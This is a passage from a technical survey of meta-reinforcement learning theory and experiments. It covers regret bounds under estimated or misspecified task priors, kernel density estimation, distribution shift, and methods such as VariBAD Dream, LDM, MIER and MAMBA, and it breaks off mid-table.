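Rimon and colleagues avoid comparing histories. They estimate the task distribution $f$ from the training tasks, call the estimate $\hat f$, and give the agent the policy $\hat\pi$ that is Bayes-optimal for $\hat f$. Lemma 3 of the paper bounds the regret of this policy:

$$\mathcal{R}(\hat\pi) \le 2\,C_{\max}\,T\,\|f - \hat f\|_1.$$

The $L_1$ error $\|f - \hat f\|_1$ is the total absolute difference between the two distributions. The proof takes three steps:

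1. For any fixed policy, the cost in each task lies between 0 and $C_{\max}T$. Replacing $f$ with $\hat f$ therefore changes its expected cost by at most $A = C_{\max}T\|f - \hat f\|_1$.
2. Under $\hat f$, the policy $\hat\pi$ costs no more than the truly Bayes-optimal policy, because $\hat\pi$ is optimal for $\hat f$.
3. Moving from $f$ to $\hat f$ and back costs at most $A$ each way, which gives $2A$ in total.

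Nothing in this argument requires different tasks to share their possible transitions, and the horizon enters only as a factor of $T$.

In the three-door example, the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose the agent estimates them as 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, an $L_1$ error of 0.4. It then opens doors 2, 1 and 3 in that order, which takes 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.9 openings on average. The best order takes 1.7, so the regret is 0.2, while the lemma's bound is 2 × 1 × 3 × 0.4 = 2.4. An estimate of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2 would cause no regret, because it leaves the order of the doors unchanged. The bound is looser here because the lemma must also cover problems in which small errors in the prior do cause regret.

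For a finite family, the agent can estimate each task's probability by its share of the training tasks. The regret bound then falls roughly as $n^{-1/2}$, faster than Tamar and colleagues' bound for finite families, and does not contain $P_{\min}$. A continuous family such as the half-circle needs another method, because two training goals almost never have exactly the same angle.

### Spreading each training task over its neighbours

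Kernel density estimation places a small bump of probability on every observed value and averages the bumps. With Gaussian bumps of width $h$ on training angles $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$, the estimate is

$$\hat f(\theta) = \frac{1}{n h \sqrt{2\pi}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\left(-\frac{(\theta - \theta_i)^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

$\hat f$ now assigns some probability to angles near each training goal, so its Bayes-optimal policy may also search the gaps between training goals.

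The width $h$, known as the bandwidth, involves a trade-off. Wide bumps blur real features of $f$, and narrow ones leave gaps where the sample happens to be thin. To limit the blurring, the theorem requires $f$ to be smooth: the densities at two points at distance $x$ may differ by at most a constant times $x^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The largest error in the estimated density is then at most a constant times

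$$h^\alpha + \sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n h^d}},$$

where $d$ is the number of task parameters. Setting the two parts equal gives the best bandwidth, $h = (\log n/n)^{1/(2\alpha+d)}$. Putting this into the error bound and then into Lemma 3 yields Theorem 6. With probability at least $1 - 1/n$,

$$\mathcal{R}(\hat\pi) \le 2\,C_{\max}\,T\,|\Theta|\,C_d \left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{2\alpha + d}}.$$

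Here $|\Theta|$ is the volume of the parameter space, which is $\pi$ for the half-circle, and $C_d$ is a constant that depends on $d$ and the smoothness of $f$.

A uniform distribution over the half-circle is technically not smooth enough, because its density drops abruptly to zero at both ends. But the large errors occur within about one bandwidth of the ends, so the $L_1$ error can still be small, which is all Lemma 3 requires.

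### From one task dimension to five

The exponent shows how the number of tasks depends on the dimension. For $\alpha = 1$ and ignoring all constants, the rate $(\log n/n)^{1/(2+d)}$ gives these values:

| Task dimensions $d$ | Rate with 1,000 tasks | Tasks needed for a rate of 0.19 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.29 | about 6,700 |
| 3 | 0.37 | about 42,500 |
| 5 | 0.49 | about 1.57 million |

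This is because a fixed number of tasks becomes sparse quickly as the number of dimensions grows. If 1,000 tasks are spread evenly over a line of length 1, an interval of length 0.19 contains about 190 of them. If they are spread over a five-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a smaller cube with sides of 0.19 contains 0.25 tasks on average. The estimate must then either use much wider bumps or rely on almost no data.

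Without further information about the tasks, no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in general, as a version of the binary-number example shows. Experiments also suggest that training tasks must vary along every relevant dimension. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a variant of RL² in ColorGrid, a grid world with varying layouts and reward functions. Adding more of either improved generalisation, but closing the gap in performance between training and test tasks required a diverse mixture of both.

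The table lists rates, which must be multiplied by large constants to bound the regret. For $d = 1$, one part of $C_d$ equals $64/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 25.5. With 1,000 half-circle tasks, the bound is therefore at least 2 × π × 25.5 × 0.19, or about 30, times $C_{\max}T$, although the regret can never exceed $C_{\max}T$. The bound drops below this maximum only after at least 75 million tasks. Theorem 6 is useful for describing how the number of tasks needed grows with dimension, but not for choosing the size of a training set.

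The same caution applies to comparing the two papers. Tamar and colleagues' rate of $n^{-1/4}$ does not get worse with dimension, and their result is preferable when $T$ is small and every task allows the same transitions. Theorem 6 is better when trials are long and the tasks have few parameters, but it is of little use when the tasks need many parameters. If every transition and cost probability on the 10 × 10 grid were a separate parameter, $d$ would be 40,800, and its rate would stay close to 1 for any feasible number of tasks.

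A stronger assumption about the task distribution can remove the exponential dependence. *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (Zhou, Chen and Chen, 2025) assumes that each task's optimal value function is a weighted sum of known features, with weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The agent then has to learn only the mean and spread of this distribution. If the spread is known, the agent's guarantee beats that of an agent without a learned prior after roughly $H^2$ tasks, where $H$ is the episode length. If the spread is unknown, it takes roughly $N^2H^2$ tasks, where $N$ is the number of episodes per task. With ten steps per episode and 20 episodes per task, these numbers are 100 and 40,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The paper also uses an easier standard of comparison, because it measures regret against posterior sampling with the true prior, not against the Bayes-optimal policy. In the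 door problem, posterior sampling itself lost 0.2 openings.

### Tasks that lie near a smaller space

A task family may have many parameters that vary together. For example, a designer could describe a half-circle goal by its two coordinates, although one angle would be enough. Theorem 9 of Rimon and colleagues covers a linear version of this situation. The method uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the $d'$ directions in which the training parameters vary most, estimates the distribution in this smaller space and maps the result back to the original one.

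The regret bound now has two parts. The part for density estimation has the same form as Theorem 6, but with $d'$ in place of $d$. If tasks with five parameters vary along a single line, its rate with 1,000 tasks improves from 0.49 to 0.19. The part for the PCA error is

$$2\,C_{\max}\,T^2\,C_g \sqrt{\min\left(\frac{C'\sqrt{d'}}{\sqrt n},\; \frac{C'^2}{n\,\Delta}\right) + \epsilon\,(d - d')}.$$

Here $C'$ depends on the overall spread of the parameters, $\Delta$ is the gap in variance between the last direction kept and the first one discarded, and $\epsilon$ is the most variance any discarded direction may have. The terms containing $n$ shrink as the number of training tasks grows, but $\epsilon(d - d')$ does not.

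The constant $C_g$ limits how much transition and cost probabilities can change when the parameters change slightly. The factor $T^2$ appears because an error in any of $T$ steps can affect the costs of all later steps. Because of this factor, even a small leftover variance can add a lot to the bound. With $T = 100$, $C_g = 1$ and $\epsilon(d - d') = 0.0004$, this part of the bound never falls below four times the maximum regret.

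The half-circle shows the limits of a linear method. If goals are uniformly distributed and their coordinates are the task parameters, the horizontal coordinate has a variance of $0.5R^2$ and the vertical one about $0.095R^2$. Keeping only the horizontal direction flattens the arc onto a line and puts most goals in the wrong place, however many training tasks there are. A curved family needs a method that can learn curved structure, such as a neural network. A sharp-edged goal disc also violates the condition on $C_g$, because a tiny shift of the goal can change the reward at a point near its edge from guaranteed to zero.

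Rimon, Jurgenson and colleagues (2024), in *MAMBA*, prove a different improvement, for tasks made of independent parts.

### VariBAD Dream: practising on imagined tasks

Rimon and colleagues test the idea with VariBAD. They treat the encoder's vector at the end of a trial as a stand-in for the unknown task parameter. Their method, VariBAD Dream, works as follows:

1. Train VariBAD normally for 5,000 iterations, so that its vectors become informative.
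2. Collect the final vectors from the real training tasks and fit a kernel density estimate to them.
3. Sample new vectors from the estimate. VariBAD's decoder predicts the rewards for each one, which creates a "dream environment" with a goal that need not appear in the training set.
4. Train the policy on a mixture of real and dream environments, and keep updating the estimate.

Dream environments differ only in their rewards, because the method leaves out VariBAD's state prediction. This suits the half-circle, where the agent's actions move it the same way in every task.

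The experiment trained agents on a fixed set of 10, 20, 30 or 40 goals and tested them on 50 new ones, with 15 random seeds. VariBAD Dream earned a higher average return than VariBAD with 20 and 30 training goals, although the paper calls the advantage modest. With 10 goals, both methods failed to a similar degree. With 40, ordinary VariBAD was already close to optimal, so adding the dream environments did not help.

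These results fit the geometry of the task. With 10 random goals, the widest stretch of the arc without a training goal averages about 49 degrees, which is too wide for bumps around the known goals to fill reliably. With 40 goals it averages about 19 degrees, and the network may generalise across much of that without help. The estimate is useful between these two cases, when the gaps still matter but the learned vectors give some information about the goals inside them.

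How the dream tasks were generated also mattered. Mixup, an alternative to the density estimate that takes random weighted averages of the real tasks' vectors, performed about as well as VariBAD without dream environments. Averages of points on a half-circle tend to fall inside it, where there are no goals. The reward maps decoded from mixup were also less varied and less realistic than those from the density estimate. Mixup had looked more promising in earlier work, where the goals filled a rectangle.

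The decoder is the part most relevant to world models, because it must predict sensible rewards for vectors that no training task produced, after learning from the same 20 or 30 tasks. The experiment shows that it can do this close to the training tasks when one parameter varies. The experiment does not test a family with several parameters, where Theorem 6 predicts the greatest difficulty.

### Known parameters, an exact planner and an unchanged distribution

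Theorem 6 requires the parameters of every training task and a way to construct the task for any other parameter value. On the half-circle, this means knowing each training angle and being able to simulate a goal at any other angle. VariBAD Dream uses learned substitutes for both. If a trial ends before the agent finds the goal, the agent's final vector reflects remaining uncertainty rather than a particular task, but the density estimate still includes it.

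The theorem contains no term for errors in a learned model. The proof of Theorem 9 suggests how large such a term could be. If a model's joint predictions of the next state and cost have an $L_1$ error of at most $\varepsilon$ for every state and action, planning with the model can increase the regret by up to $2C_{\max}\varepsilon T^2$. For $T = 100$, this bound equals the maximum regret when the error is 0.005 per step. The actual increase may be far smaller, but measuring the average prediction error on the training tasks is not enough to rule out a large one.

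The theorem also requires an exactly Bayes-optimal policy for $\hat f$. VariBAD Dream instead trains a neural network policy with an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm, and the bound does not account for how far this policy falls short of optimal. Later theory often makes a similar simplification. *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2024) assumes perfect training and notes that related work on transfer from simulation to reality starts from an exact Bayes-optimal policy.

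Finally, the new tasks must come from the same distribution $f$ as the training tasks. If all the training goals lie on the right half of the arc and the test goals on the left, more training tasks improve $\hat f$ only as an estimate of the training distribution. Liu (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, therefore classes both papers' results as in-distribution and derives a bound with an extra term for the mismatch between the training and test distributions.

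## Separated training and test tasks: what the guarantees still say

The bounds for the half-circle compare policies under a single task distribution. When the test tasks come from a different one, the trained policy may still be Bayes-optimal, but for the wrong prior. How much performance it loses depends mainly on whether the training prior gave the test tasks any probability.

### The doors with reversed probabilities

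Suppose an agent has learned the three-door problem with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the test reverses them to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The agent still opens doors 1, 2 and 3 in that order. This takes 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.3 openings on average, while the best order takes 1.7, so the regret is 0.6. A random order would take 2 on average, so the agent would have done better here without its training.

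The change affects posterior sampling less, because it sometimes opens door 3 first even with the old probabilities as its prior. With that prior it needs about 2.10 openings on average, compared with 1.90 with the right one. Either agent finds the reward within three openings, since each empty door rules out one task and never the true one.

Lemma 3 of Rimon and colleagues holds for any wrong prior, including one that is wrong because the tasks have changed. The $L_1$ distance between the two priors is 0.6, so the lemma bounds the regret at 2 × 1 × 3 × 0.6 = 3.6. This bound is uninformative because no search has a cost above 3.

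Loose constants are part of the problem. Every order takes between 1 and 3 openings in every task, so the span is 2, and a change of prior can shift the expected number of openings by at most this span times half the $L_1$ distance. Repeating the lemma's argument with the span gives a limit of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 on the regret. This is twice the true regret, but it is tighter than the limit of 2 that the span alone gives.

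### A fourth door with prior zero

If we add a fourth door that never hid the reward in training, the prior becomes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0). When the reward is behind this door, Bayes' rule gives 0/0 after three empty doors, because the observations rule out the first three tasks and the fourth had a prior probability of zero. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, allow any belief at this point and suggest the original prior as a default. An agent that uses this default opens door 1 again and never reaches door 4.

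A little noise makes the belief well defined but doesn't help. Suppose the agent overlooks the reward 1% of the time. After one failed look behind each of the first three doors, their probabilities have all shrunk by the same factor, so normalising gives the belief (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0) again. Because the prior gives the fourth door zero probability, the agent can only attribute its failures to oversight, and it keeps returning to the first three doors however often it finds nothing.

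If training had instead given door 4 a probability of 0.001, the same agent would open each of the other doors twice and then open door 4 on its seventh attempt. Simchowitz and colleagues call this tiny prior probability a "grain of truth". They point out that it is enough when the agent has a very long time to learn, but is of little use in short trials.

Kernel density estimation supplies such a grain, because a Gaussian kernel is positive everywhere. Ten bandwidths from the kernel's centre, however, its density has fallen by a factor of $e^{50}$, or about 5 × 10²¹. An exact planner could still use this probability, but an agent that trains on sampled tasks, as in VariBAD Dream, would in practice never encounter a task that rare.

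### Why the bound fails for disjoint supports

When the training prior gives no probability to any test task, the $L_1$ distance is 2, its maximum. Lemma 3 then bounds the regret by $4C_{\max}T$, four times the largest possible regret. With tighter constants, the bound is still twice the largest possible regret.

A better proof could not fix this, because the $L_1$ distance is the same for every pair of distributions with disjoint supports. Suppose the training goals lie at even degrees on the half-circle and the test goals at odd degrees. A search along the arc would probably find nearly all the test goals. If the test goals were far from the arc, the same search would find none. The distance is 2 in both cases, so a bound that depends only on this distance must allow for total failure.

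### Simchowitz and colleagues: acting on samples from the wrong belief

The main theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues covers agents whose actions respond smoothly to their beliefs. Let $f$ be the training prior, $g$ the test prior, and $\varepsilon$ the total variation distance between them, which is half the $L_1$ distance. Let $\pi_f$ and $\pi_g$ be the same algorithm run with each prior, and $J_g$ the expected total reward on tasks from $g$. Then

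$$|J_g(\pi_g) - J_g(\pi_f)| \le 2\,k\,T^2\,\varepsilon\,B,$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $B$ is the range of the expected reward per step. The number $k$ limits how strongly the algorithm reacts to its belief: if the belief changes by $x$, the action probabilities may change by at most $kx$. For posterior sampling, $k = 1$.

The proof takes three steps:

1. The two agents' trajectories can differ only if their actions differ at some step, so it is enough to add up the differences in action probabilities over $T$ steps.
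2. At each step, this difference is at most $k$ times the difference between the two beliefs. Averaged over the trajectories, the difference between the beliefs is at most $2\varepsilon$, however much evidence has come in.
3. The trajectories therefore differ with probability at most $2kT\varepsilon$, and a different trajectory costs at most $BT$.

The paper proves the theorem for bandits, where actions have no effect on later states, and then extends it to POMDPs, which include the hidden-task problem of meta-RL. The theorem does not cover Bayes-optimal policies in general, because their choices can change too sharply with beliefs for any modest $k$. For example, if an agent's beliefs about two doors are 0.401 and 0.399, a change of 0.002 can reverse its choice entirely.

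For the reversed doors, $\varepsilon = 0.3$, so the bound is 2 × 3² × 0.3 = 5.4, but posterior sampling loses only about 0.2. The bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(2kT)$, which is 0.005 for posterior sampling over 100 steps. With disjoint supports, the bound is $2kT$ times the largest possible loss.

A constructed example in the paper shows that the factor $T^2$ is unavoidable in the worst case. One of a very large number of ordinary actions gives a high reward. A special action is better still with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Otherwise its reward is close to zero, but the exact value identifies the best ordinary action. Posterior sampling with the right prior tries the special action with probability of about $\varepsilon$ per step and, after trying it, gets nearly the maximum reward. With a prior under which the special action is never best, posterior sampling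 never tries it and so never gets this information. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 100 steps, the loss is about 5 out of a possible 100, and the upper bound is 20.

The paper's simulations do not include a fourth-door case, since even the misspecified priors in them cover every true task.

### Liu: separating the shift from memorisation

Liu bounds the generalisation gap, here the average return on the $n$ training tasks minus the expected return on test tasks. For rewards between 0 and 1, the gap is at most

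$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(f \,\|\, g)} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,I(\theta; w_{1:n})}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\sum_{i} I(\phi_i; w_i \mid \theta)}{n}}\right).$$

The mutual information $I(\theta; w_{1:n})$ measures how much information the trained parameters $\theta$ contain about the particular training tasks $w_1, \dots, w_n$, so it is large for an agent that has memorised them. The last term measures how much each adapted policy $\phi_i$ contains about its own task, and it remains positive even with unlimited training tasks. The KL term measures the shift from training to test tasks and does not shrink as training tasks are added.

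For the reversed doors, the KL divergence is about 0.27, so the first term is 74% of the maximum return $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is an informative limit before the other terms are added. The divergence is infinite when the supports are disjoint. It is also infinite if the training set contains even one task that cannot occur in the test, so the bound oddly penalises broad training.

If the test distribution includes all the training tasks and some new ones, the bound stays finite. Suppose 10% of test draws are new and the rest follow $f$. The first term is then $\sqrt{-2\ln 0.9}$, or 46% of the maximum return. This is looser than the obvious limit of 10%, since total failure on a tenth of the draws can reduce the average return by at most a tenth of the maximum. The bound therefore provides no evidence about behaviour on the new tasks, even though it is finite.

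Liu's Lemma 4 splits the divergence into parts for the starting state, the dynamics and the rewards, and multiplies the last two by the number of steps. An engineer could use this split to see which part of a shift matters. The divergence compares how two environments behave, so with enough noise it can be finite even for a new task. Suppose the next state has Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and the new task shifts its mean by $\Delta$. Each step then contributes $\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$, and over 100 steps the first term stays below the maximum return only if $\Delta$ is less than a tenth of $\sigma$. Without noise, as on the half-circle, any difference makes the divergence infinite.

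To avoid infinite values, Liu proves another bound for test tasks that are a subset of the training tasks, so it does not apply to unseen tasks. Adding training tasks unrelated to the test tasks may not help and may even loosen this bound.

### MrCoM: a bound on a world model's error

*MrCoM* (Xiong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) studies a world model directly. It trains one model on merged data from three simulated robots (a hopper, a walker and a cheetah) with varying bodies and target speeds. The model receives recent observations and actions as context. One extra loss penalises the model for storing details that the context and action cannot predict, and another improves its predictions where they matter for estimating returns.

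Their Theorem 6 bounds the difference between a policy's return in a real task and in the learned model. If the errors in the policy and the state representation are zero, it reduces to

$$|J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{model}}(\pi)| \le \frac{2\gamma\,R\,\epsilon_T}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $R$ is the maximum reward per step and $\epsilon_T$ is the largest error in the predicted transition probabilities. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_T = 0.001$, this is about 20% of the maximum return. The bound becomes uninformative once $\epsilon_T$ exceeds about 0.005.

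The theorem assumes that observations from all tasks map into one shared space, where equal states have equal dynamics. It defines both this assumption and $\epsilon_T$ only for tasks drawn from the training distribution. The inequality would still hold on a new task if it used the model's error on that task, but the theorem does not imply that this error is small. The theorem also has no term for errors in predicted rewards, although the experiments vary the target speed, which changes the reward.

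In the experiments, Xiong and colleagues trained with body sizes within 5% or 10% of the default and tested on the same range or one twice as wide. In one set of tests they also widened the range of target speeds. Averaged over the three robots and both training ranges, the normalised returns are:

| What varies | Test range | MrCoM | DreamerV3 | CaDM | MAMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body and speed | Same | 51 | 47 | 42 | 40 |
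| Body and speed | Wider | 48 | 39 | 37 | 30 |
| Body only | Same | 62 | 55 | 55 | 52 |
| Body only | Wider | 52 | 46 | 48 | 41 |

CaDM infers the dynamics from recent steps, and MAMBA adapts Dreamer to meta-RL. MrCoM has the best average in every row, but it doesn't win every individual comparison. The paper reports 11 wins out of 12 when body and speed both vary, but its own figures show 10. When only the body varies, MrCoM is best in just two of the six comparisons with a wider range. Most standard deviations are around 10 to 15 points, with five random seeds.

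These results are also not zero-shot, because for each target task the method collects new data, trains a new policy and continues to train the world model. At the start of an episode, it fills the context with expert trajectories. The wider ranges contain the training ranges, so some test tasks are not new. The results are therefore evidence that a shared model is a good starting point for further training on a moderately different task.

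### Two experiments with separate tasks

When the training and test distributions have disjoint supports, none of these bounds is informative about performance on the new tasks unless someone measures the model's error on those tasks. Two earlier experiments tested such cases. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling* (Mendonca, Geng and colleagues, 2020) introduced MIER, which refits its model during the test. *Improving Generalization in Meta-RL with Imaginary Tasks from Latent Dynamics Mixture* (Lee and Chung, 2021) used a method called LDM to try to prepare the agent in advance.

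| Method | Problem | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDM | Goal in a 7 × 7 grid | 18 cells | 27 other cells |
| LDM | Direction of a four-legged "ant" | 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | 45°, 135°, 225°, 315° |
| LDM | Distance of the ant's goal | 0–1 and 2.5–3 | 1.75 |
| LDM | Cheetah's target speed | 0–0.5 and 3–3.5 | Five speeds from 0.75 to 2.75 |
| MIER | Cheetah's target speed | 0–2.5 or 0–1.5 | 2.5–3 |
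| MIER | Ant's direction | Three quarters of a circle | The last quarter |
| MIER | Cheetah with reversed joints | Three of the first five joints | The sixth joint and two others |

Most of the LDM tests are interpolations, while the MIER tests are extrapolations or new combinations.

### LDM: mixing tasks in advance

LDM combines a recurrent policy with an encoder and decoder like VariBAD's. Fourteen parallel workers practise on real training tasks. Two more practise on imaginary ones, for which the method takes a weighted sum of the first workers' task vectors $m^{(i)}$ and the decoder predicts the rewards:

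$$\hat m = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, m^{(i)}, \qquad \alpha_i = \beta\, d_i - \frac{\beta - 1}{n}.$$

The $d_i$ are random positive numbers that sum to 1, so the weights $\alpha_i$ also sum to 1. With $\beta = 1$, the imaginary task is a weighted average of training tasks. A larger $\beta$ can make some weights negative, and the task may then lie outside the training range.

The fourth-door problem also appeared in the decoder. It had learned from the training tasks that certain cells never contain a reward, so it predicted no reward there for any value of $m$. To prevent this, Lee and Chung randomly blanked out 70% of the decoder's state input during training, which forced it to rely on $m$. The decoder then predicted some chance of a reward in the test cells from the start. Without this step, LDM was only slightly better than RL², the plain recurrent agent.

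In the grid, an agent had four episodes of 30 steps to find the goal and return to it. LDM reached 19 of the 27 test goals on average, while VariBAD failed on most of them despite performing optimally on the training goals. LDM searched the training cells first and then the others, much as a Bayesian agent would if it assigned a low prior probability to the new cells. The absolute result is less impressive, because an agent that simply swept the grid could visit every cell within two episodes.

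On the ant and cheetah problems, LDM again had higher returns than every other method trained on the same tasks, including MIER. VariBAD did best on all three problems when it could train on the full range of tasks. The test tasks in these problems differ only in their rewards, so the results provide no evidence about new dynamics.

LDM also requires some knowledge of the shift. In a variant of the grid with test goals both between and beyond the training goals, raising $\beta$ improved returns on the outer goals and lowered them on the inner ones. For the ant's goal distance, Lee and Chung used $\beta = 2$ because averages of many goals in all directions end up near the centre. On the cheetah problem, test returns declined as training went on, and a designer without test tasks would not know when to stop training. In *Task-Aware Virtual Training*, Kim, Park and colleagues later developed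 a related method that learns task vectors differently, with the aim of preserving the tasks' characteristics in the virtual tasks.

### MIER: refitting the model during the test

MIER's model predicts the next state and reward from the current state, the action and a context vector $\phi$. The policy also receives $\phi$. Training adjusts the model so that a few gradient steps on $\phi$ are enough to fit a new task. In the out-of-distribution tests, the method works as follows:

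1. Collect 200 or 400 steps of experience in the new task, equal to one or two episodes.
2. Update $\phi$ by gradient descent to improve the model's predictions on this data. For the speed tasks, also update the rest of the model.
3. Take states from old training tasks, choose new actions with the current policy, and use the refitted model to predict the outcomes. This is the relabelling step.
4. Train the policy on these synthetic transitions.

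The policy needs the last two steps because a good $\phi$ for an unfamiliar task may be unlike any the policy has received before. The model predicts only one step at a time from real states, so its errors do not build up over a long imagined trajectory. When only the rewards differ between tasks, MIER learns only a reward model and leaves the recorded transitions unchanged.

Mendonca and colleagues compared MIER with several earlier methods, using three random seeds. MIER matched the best of them when the cheetah had trained at speeds up to 2.5, and beat them all when training speeds only went up to 1.5. It was well ahead on the ant's unseen directions, although every method did worse on directions further from the training range. Refitting $\phi$ alone beat the earlier methods on the cheetah with reversed joints. On a harder version with the ant, refitting alone only equalled one of them,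 and the advantage came from relabelling.

Gradient descent gives MIER a kind of guarantee that does not depend on the training distribution. Under suitable smoothness conditions, each small step improves the model's fit to the new data, whatever task the data came from. But the guarantee covers only the data collected so far, and a model can fit 400 transitions well and still be wrong about states the agent has not visited. As a partial safeguard, MIER holds out a fifth of the data and uses synthetic transitions only if the model predicts the held-out data well enough.

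MIER's test problems suit this approach because a running robot receives evidence about its target speed, direction or joints at almost every step. In the four-door problem, refitting the model on three empty doors would provide no information about the fourth, and the agent would still need an incentive to open it.

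## MAMBA: Dreamer used for meta-reinforcement learning

LDM and MIER use learned models to supply extra training data for the policy, while Dreamer's policy learns entirely from its model's predictions. In MAMBA, Rimon and colleagues adapt DreamerV3 to meta-RL trials that consist of several episodes of the same task.

### Three changes to DreamerV3

MAMBA adds the latest reward and the current time step to each observation. The agent needs the reward to identify the task, and when Rimon and colleagues left it out in a problem with three hidden goals, the return fell from 156 to 11.5. The time step helps the model predict when an episode will end and the agent will return to the start.

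During training, MAMBA also encodes whole trials, whereas DreamerV3 encodes 64-step pieces of stored experience without the steps that came before. In a trial with three episodes of 300 steps, a piece from the third episode excludes the first, in which the agent may have found the goal. The model then has to predict the reward without information about its location, and it isn't trained to retain that information. After encoding a trial, MAMBA computes the model and policy losses at randomly chosen steps, so each update uses as many latent states as in DreamerV3, although computing them takes longer.

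The last change in MAMBA is a schedule that starts training with only the first part of each trial and gradually extends it to the full length, because an untrained model is inaccurate over long sequences. Without the schedule, the return was about the same, but training took 44 hours instead of 34.

### One-step and whole-trajectory reconstruction

Rimon and colleagues call VariBAD's reconstruction of the whole trajectory "global" and Dreamer's one-step prediction "local". They expected local prediction to work better on tasks with several parts that the agent handles one at a time.

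The test problem, Rooms-N, is a row of N small rooms joined by corridors. Each room has 3 × 3 cells and a hidden goal in one corner, and the agent must reach the goals in order from left to right. Reaching a goal gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives a reward of −0.1. All goals except the last give a reward only once per episode, so the agent should find them all and then stay on the last one. The best agent searches room by room in the first episode and goes straight to each goal in later ones.

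With global reconstruction, VariBAD's latent vector has to describe every room while the agent is still searching one. In an example with four rooms, the decoder wrongly predicted rewards in cells next to the agent, and the agent stayed where it was. Rimon and colleagues then trained a variant of VariBAD that reconstructs only a window of 10 transitions around the current step. Its predictions were better near the agent and worse far away, and the agent came closer to optimal behaviour.

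The returns only weakly support this explanation. With five rooms, ordinary VariBAD scored 0.9, the local variant 15.1 and MAMBA 113.1, so the shorter window closed only about an eighth of the gap between ordinary VariBAD and MAMBA. The rest could come from Dreamer's larger networks, its different kind of memory or its way of training the policy. The four-room results can't resolve this because two of the paper's tables are inconsistent. One lists a return of 88.1 for ordinary VariBAD, while the other lists 14.1 for ordinary VariBAD and 88.1 for the local variant.

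A model trained on one-step prediction can still learn to remember information across episodes. If the agent finds the goal in room 5 during the first episode, remembering its location improves the model's predictions when the agent returns there in the second. The loss encourages this memory only if the encoded sequence includes both visits, so local reconstruction needs whole trials to work well in meta-RL.

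### Tasks made of independent parts

The kernel density bound for the half-circle worsens quickly as the number of task parameters grows. Rimon and colleagues show that this need not happen when a task consists of independent parts. In their definition, part $i$ has parameters drawn from its own distribution $f_i$ and occupies a fixed span of the trial. The agent carries its state from one part to the next.

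Their method estimates each $f_i$ separately, combines the estimates and gives the agent the Bayes-optimal policy $\hat\pi$ for the result. With $n$ training tasks and trials of $T$ steps, Theorem 3 bounds the regret by

$$\mathcal{R}(\hat\pi) \le 2\,R_{\max}\,T\,|\Theta_{\max}|\,C_{d_{\max}}\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{2\alpha+d_{\max}}}.$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step, $\alpha$ again measures smoothness, and $d_{\max}$ and $|\Theta_{\max}|$ are the largest dimension and volume of any part's parameter space. The exponent depends on the largest part, not on the sum of the parts.

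To see why, suppose that each of five rooms hides its goal at some point along one wall, so a task has five parameters. A sample of 1,000 tasks is sparse in five dimensions, but it contains 1,000 goal positions for each room. An agent that knows the rooms are independent can estimate five one-dimensional distributions and combine them, which covers 1,000⁵, or 10¹⁵, combinations of observed positions. For $\alpha = 1$ and ignoring constants, this lowers the rate from 0.49 to 0.19, the same as for a single one-dimensional task. A single goal in a five-dimensional space also has five parameters, but the agent cannot search for it one coordinate at a time, and the paper presents it as a much harder problem.

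The published proof has a gap. It compares the true and estimated distributions part by part and assumes that the agent's starting state in each part is the same under both, although this state depends on what happened in earlier parts. A slightly weaker argument avoids the problem. When the parts are independent, the $L_1$ error of the combined estimate is at most the sum of the separate errors, so Lemma 3 from the half-circle analysis gives

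$$\mathcal{R}(\hat\pi) \le 2\,R_{\max}\,T\sum_i \|f_i - \hat f_i\|_1.$$

For five equal parts, this bound is five times larger but has the same exponent. Unlike the paper's definition, which uses fixed time spans, it also covers the case where the agent decides when to leave a room and can return to it in later episodes, as in Rooms-N.

The weaker argument also covers one kind of distribution shift, which the paper does not discuss. Suppose the goals in rooms 1 and 2 always have matching positions in training but vary independently in the test. Most test tasks then lie outside the training support, but the separate estimates are still right for each room, so the bound still holds. This is an example of combinatorial interpolation. The designer has to know in advance that the rooms will be independent, since their goals always match in the training tasks.

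In the actual Rooms-N problem, the goals are in corners, so their distribution lacks the smoothness that the theorem requires. An agent can instead estimate the distribution by counting how often the goal appears in each corner. If there are five rooms and all four corners are possible, counting each room separately means estimating 4 frequencies per room, or 20 in total, rather than 1,024 for all combinations.

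MAMBA doesn't estimate any of these distributions. Rimon and colleagues use the theorem to motivate local prediction, but they don't prove that a network trained this way finds the independent parts. Their experiments also don't vary the number of training tasks, which is the quantity in the theorem.

### Returns and training steps

The table gives average returns over whole trials, with four random seeds. "Dreamer" is DreamerV3 with the same network sizes and settings as MAMBA. It must also have received rewards as observations, because it scored 143 on Rooms-3, where MAMBA scored 11.5 without them. The last column gives the approximate number of environment steps to convergence, in millions, first for VariBAD and then for Dreamer and MAMBA.

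| Problem | RL² | VariBAD | Dreamer | MAMBA | Steps (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point navigation | 239 | 218 | 240 | 242 | 10 / 2 |
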